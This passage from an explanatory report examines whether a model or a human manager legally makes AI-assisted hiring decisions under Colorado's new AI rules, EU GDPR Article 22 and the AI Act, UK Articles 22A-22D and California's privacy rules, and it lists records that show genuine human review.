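A flip rate from close cases doesn't apply to easy ones. Managers who follow a coin flip between two equally good finalists may still refuse a plainly unsuitable one, and a test with planted errors would show whether they do. The audit also covers only the choices someone thought to list. Herdagdelen and colleagues knew that their analysts faced four choices because they had designed the task. In ordinary work, an agent may settle a question without mentioning it, and a coin flip won't reveal that. An analyst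 can look for unmentioned choices by asking the agent to list every assumption that a competent colleague might have made differently, then rerunning the analysis with the two or three most important ones changed.

If the flip rate is high, the company has to decide whether that is acceptable. For the layout of an internal web page, it can let the model choose and stop asking a person to sign off. For a hire, it should have managers commit to a view first, or have the model argue both sides, as the researchers suggest. It should then measure the flip rate again, because there is little evidence that either remedy works.

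## Showing a regulator or court who decided

A rejected applicant or a regulator may want to know whether the model decided or only advised, because the company's legal duties often depend on the answer. In the hiring example, two groups of people miss out. The model drops 190 applicants before the manager sees them, and she turns down nine of the ten on the shortlist. Four legal tests treat these groups differently:

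| Law | What counts as more than advice | The nine she turned down | The 190 the model dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The output materially influenced the decision | Covered if she saw the ranking, unless the company shows that it was a minor factor | Covered, because the model limited her options |
| European Union (GDPR) | The decision was solely automated, or somebody drew strongly on an automated score | Covered if she drew strongly on the ranking | Very probably covered |
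| United Kingdom | No person was meaningfully involved | Not covered if her review was real | Covered if nobody reviewed them |
| California | The technology replaced or substantially replaced human decision-making | Not covered if she understood the ranking, analysed other evidence and could change the result | Covered if nobody reviewed them and the company falls under the state's privacy law |

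The tests differ mainly in how they apply to the nine. A company that prepares to defend only the manager's final choice therefore overlooks most of the people it rejected.

None of these tests applies to an ordinary patch, because a patch isn't a decision about a person. They could apply if the patched program screens applicants or borrowers.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one about transparency, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) explains. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. An output "materially influences" such a decision if it meets two conditions:

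- it is a "non-de minimis" factor, meaning more than a negligible one;
- it affects the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending.

The law excludes trivial and clerical uses, and tools used solely to organise or summarise information for certain kinds of human review.

The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision, Rule 6.2. The rule presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. Once it is clear that the manager saw the ranking, the employer has to produce evidence that the ranking didn't materially influence the decision.

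In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

According to Staney, the evidence that counts includes the following:

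- she independently reviewed substantial information other than the output;
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- she had the authority to conduct her own review;
- she had the expertise to do it;
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Most of these items concern the manager's opportunity to judge independently. They don't establish that she used it, as Anthropic's trial with the 50 analysts illustrates. A company could honestly produce the same evidence about a manager who nearly always follows the model.

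The state had considered a stricter version. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, "Standard 1" defined a de minimis factor as one with only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact. One way to rebut the presumption was to show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before the output was available to her. "Standard 2" defined a de minimis factor as one that wasn't substantial, and made independent review, authority and expertise relevant. The department chose Standard 2 for its October draft, and Staney lists similar evidence from the final rules. Standard 1 would have given managers a stronger reason to record their views before seeing the output.

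### Does the presumption cover a filter?

Both August standards also presumed material influence when an output "constrains an option set" or sets a threshold. They covered outputs that a decision-maker reviewed and outputs used to screen the information she received. This wording fits the 190 applicants well. Staney's quotations from the adopted Rule 6.2 mention ranks, scores, classifications and recommendations that the employer reviews, but they don't show whether the rule kept the words about option sets. A company with an automatic filter would need to check the adopted text.

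The answer affects who has to prove what. If the presumption covers only outputs that somebody reviews, it may not apply to the low scores of applicants the manager never saw. A company could then avoid the presumption by hiding the scores from her while letting the model pick the ten.

Using a model to remove applicants before anyone looks at their applications would probably not avoid Colorado's law, because the statute lists "constraining" among the ways an output can affect a decision. The model's influence isn't hard to prove in such a case. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, contains a very similar example. An employer's tool selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the draft treats the tool as covered and discusses the notices the employer sends to the other 77.

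### What follows in Colorado, and when

The technology may legally have a material influence on a decision, but the company must then tell people about it beforehand and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what role it played. A rejected applicant can also ask for a human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. Staney reports that the company has to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI may not assist in the review.

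In the hiring example, this could mean 199 explanations for one vacancy. If one rejected applicant in twenty asks for a review, someone has to reread about ten applications without AI, possibly after the company has filled the post.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Staney wrote on 3 December that the attorney general had adopted the rules but they were not yet final. Enforcement is on hold, which Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, attributes to a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026 against the earlier law. Tech Jack Solutions names the case as *xAI LLC v. Weiser* and reports that the attorney general agreed to the stay on 27 April. According to Staney, the court's order lasts until two weeks after the judge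 rules on xAI's challenge.

Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. But the hold doesn't change when the law takes effect, and a company can't create a record afterward of what a manager thought before she saw a ranking.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The regulation's introduction gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

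In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far a company can avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign each one. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

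The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's action counted as a decision, people would have no effective protection, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had arrived at the score.

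The ruling applies most directly to hiring when an outside vendor runs the model. If the company nearly always takes the vendor's first choice, the vendor may be making the decision under Article 22, even though it never speaks to an applicant. The ruling's application is less clear when the company runs the model itself. The gap in protection is smaller then, because the same company has the score and makes the decision. But the Court also read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and that reading doesn't depend on two companies being involved.

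The judges didn't say how often a decision-maker must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Following it in "almost all cases" means rarely overriding it, which is weak evidence of deference. A company would do better to show a court what its managers choose when they can't see the ranking.

European data protection authorities accepted in 2018 guidelines that automatic filtering may be necessary for a contract when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. The argument for necessity is much weaker with 200 applications, which a manager could read in a week. The guidelines also warn companies against fabricating human involvement and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

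In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated means after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Uber therefore needed evidence of what its reviewers had done.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as individual decisions. It classes AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

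The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't "materially influence" the outcome. One exemption covers systems that only perform a "preparatory task", such as indexing or translating files. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to assess things such as their performance at work. A model that ranks applicants by suitability does this, so it isn't exempt, even though its shortlist may look like preparation for the manager's decision. A program that only converts the applications to one file format could be exempt.

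These high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed that date to 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an employer can't wait until then to work out who decides.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling was used to reach the decision.

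The new articles are more permissive than the EU's rule. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Companies may otherwise make significant decisions automatically if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They have to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

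A manager who interviews ten people and can refuse them all is meaningfully involved in choosing among them, but that doesn't make her involved in rejecting the other 190 applicants. If she approved the filtering criteria and reread 15 rejected applications, she was involved in designing the filter and in those 15 cases, but it would be a stretch to say she took part in the remaining 175 rejections.

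Public officials also have a duty to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it, whether or not a decision was solely automated. Lord Diplock set out this test in the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which the House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. The minister had ordered a local council to proceed with a school reorganisation that its newly elected members wanted to halt.

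The argument for applying *Tameside* to AI is that an official who signs a model's recommendation must still take reasonable steps to inform herself. If she doesn't know what evidence the model used, what it left out or how often it is wrong in similar cases, she may not have enough information to decide lawfully. Her signature would show that she had formal authority, but not that she had taken those steps.

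The argument has limits, because ministers have long relied on summaries by civil servants, and courts normally let officials judge how much inquiry is enough, intervening only when that judgement was unreasonable. If an official read a well-tested model's summary and checked the important facts, the decision would probably survive a legal challenge.

The related 2020 ruling in *Bridges* helps the argument, though it rests on equality law. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep details of the software secret did not excuse the police from that duty.

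*Tameside* binds public authorities, so it doesn't help someone rejected by a private company. It matters more for an official who signs AI recommendations on benefits, licences or school places.

### California's narrower test

California's new rules under its privacy law also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It does so if the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she:

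1. knows how to interpret and use the output;
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
3. has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The manager meets this test if she understands the ranking, reads the applications, interviews the candidates and can reject the model's choice. Her decision about the nine then falls outside the rules, whereas in Colorado she would have to rebut the presumption. If she knows only that a higher score is better and always hires the first candidate on the list, she fails the first two requirements, even if her contract lets her choose freely.

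Nobody is involved in rejecting the 190, so the rules cover those decisions if they cover the company. California exempts businesses below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 people or households. Colorado has no such exemption and also covers nonprofits.

Covered businesses generally have to let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An exception for hiring could remove much of this protection. A business doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the technology solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

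### Too broad or too narrow?

Industry groups object that Colorado's test covers too much. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that "non-de minimis" sets a much lower threshold than California's rules and could disrupt routine business and employment decisions. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) criticised the October draft for presuming influence whenever the outcome matched an output the decision-maker had reviewed. The presumption would then cover a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the model, so the test would penalise accuracy.

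Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but the presumption puts the burden on the party that can most easily produce the evidence. A rejected applicant can't tell whether the manager opened her application, while the company can record it. The penalty for accuracy is also modest, since a company that can't rebut the presumption mainly has to disclose that it used the model and offer a review.

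The Chamber also wanted the state to exclude programs that apply fixed human criteria, because they exercise no discretion. This argument is reasonable for a rule such as "must hold a nursing licence", which the manager set and anyone can check. It is much less convincing for a rule such as "must score at least 70" when a model produces the score, because the cut-off then only puts the model's assessment into effect.

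The opposite objection is that narrow tests encourage nominal review. A company that employs one trained person with authority to change the results can claim that a human decided, and it has an incentive to make that person's job as quick as possible. California's analysis requirement should prevent this in theory, but a regulator would need evidence of the analysis. Staney makes a similar point about Colorado, where employers bought these tools to help recruiters get through candidates faster and now need to show that the recruiter took enough time.

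The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations urged Colorado to strengthen its draft rules. Another comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, proposed keeping records of what human reviewers considered. An honest company could use these records under a broad test to show that its manager did her own work. They would also be useful under a narrow test, because a regulator could check them to find out whether she had.

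### Records to keep

No company can guarantee that a court will accept its account. The following records are designed for Colorado's test and include the earlier written judgement from the stricter August standard. They should also be enough to answer most questions about human involvement under the other laws.

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The model's version and settings, the criteria and their weights, and who approved them and when | Who set the standard |
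| Every application the model received, its score or rank, and the rule or score that removed it | What happened to the 190 |
| What the manager saw, in what order, and when the ranking became visible to her | Whether the model could have influenced her first view |
| Her dated note on each applicant, written before that time | What she thought without the model |
| The applications she opened, with her interview notes and work samples | Whether she reviewed substantial other evidence |
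| The time set aside for the review, and the time she used | Whether she could have done it properly |
| Her training, her written authority to refuse everyone, and what would have happened to the post if she had | Whether she was free to disagree |
| Her choice, her reasons, and any fact that changed her mind | Whether evidence other than the ranking supports the result |
| Her searches among the dropped applicants, and any she restored | Whether the shortlist limited her choice in practice |
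| Notices, requests for review, and the reviewers' findings | Whether the company met its duties afterwards |

The company should make these records while it decides, because a manager who reconstructs her reasons six months later may leave out the model's role. She also shouldn't have the model write her reasons, because the record would then show the model's reasoning under her name.

If the manager never considered the 190 applications, the company can't produce a note from her about them. Its honest options are to say that the model rejected them and provide the notices, explanations and appeals that the law requires, or to have a person with authority read each application before rejecting it. At five minutes each, reading all 190 takes about 16 hours. That is practical for some vacancies, but for others it would defeat the purpose of using the model.

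Detailed records can also hurt the company. A log showing that the manager had each application open for 40 seconds is evidence that her review was nominal. The company should look at its logs after the first few vacancies, while it can still give her more time.

Colorado requires companies to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after the decision. In Europe and the UK, a company must not keep personal data longer than it needs to. It should therefore set a deletion date when it creates the records and suspend deletion if an applicant complains.
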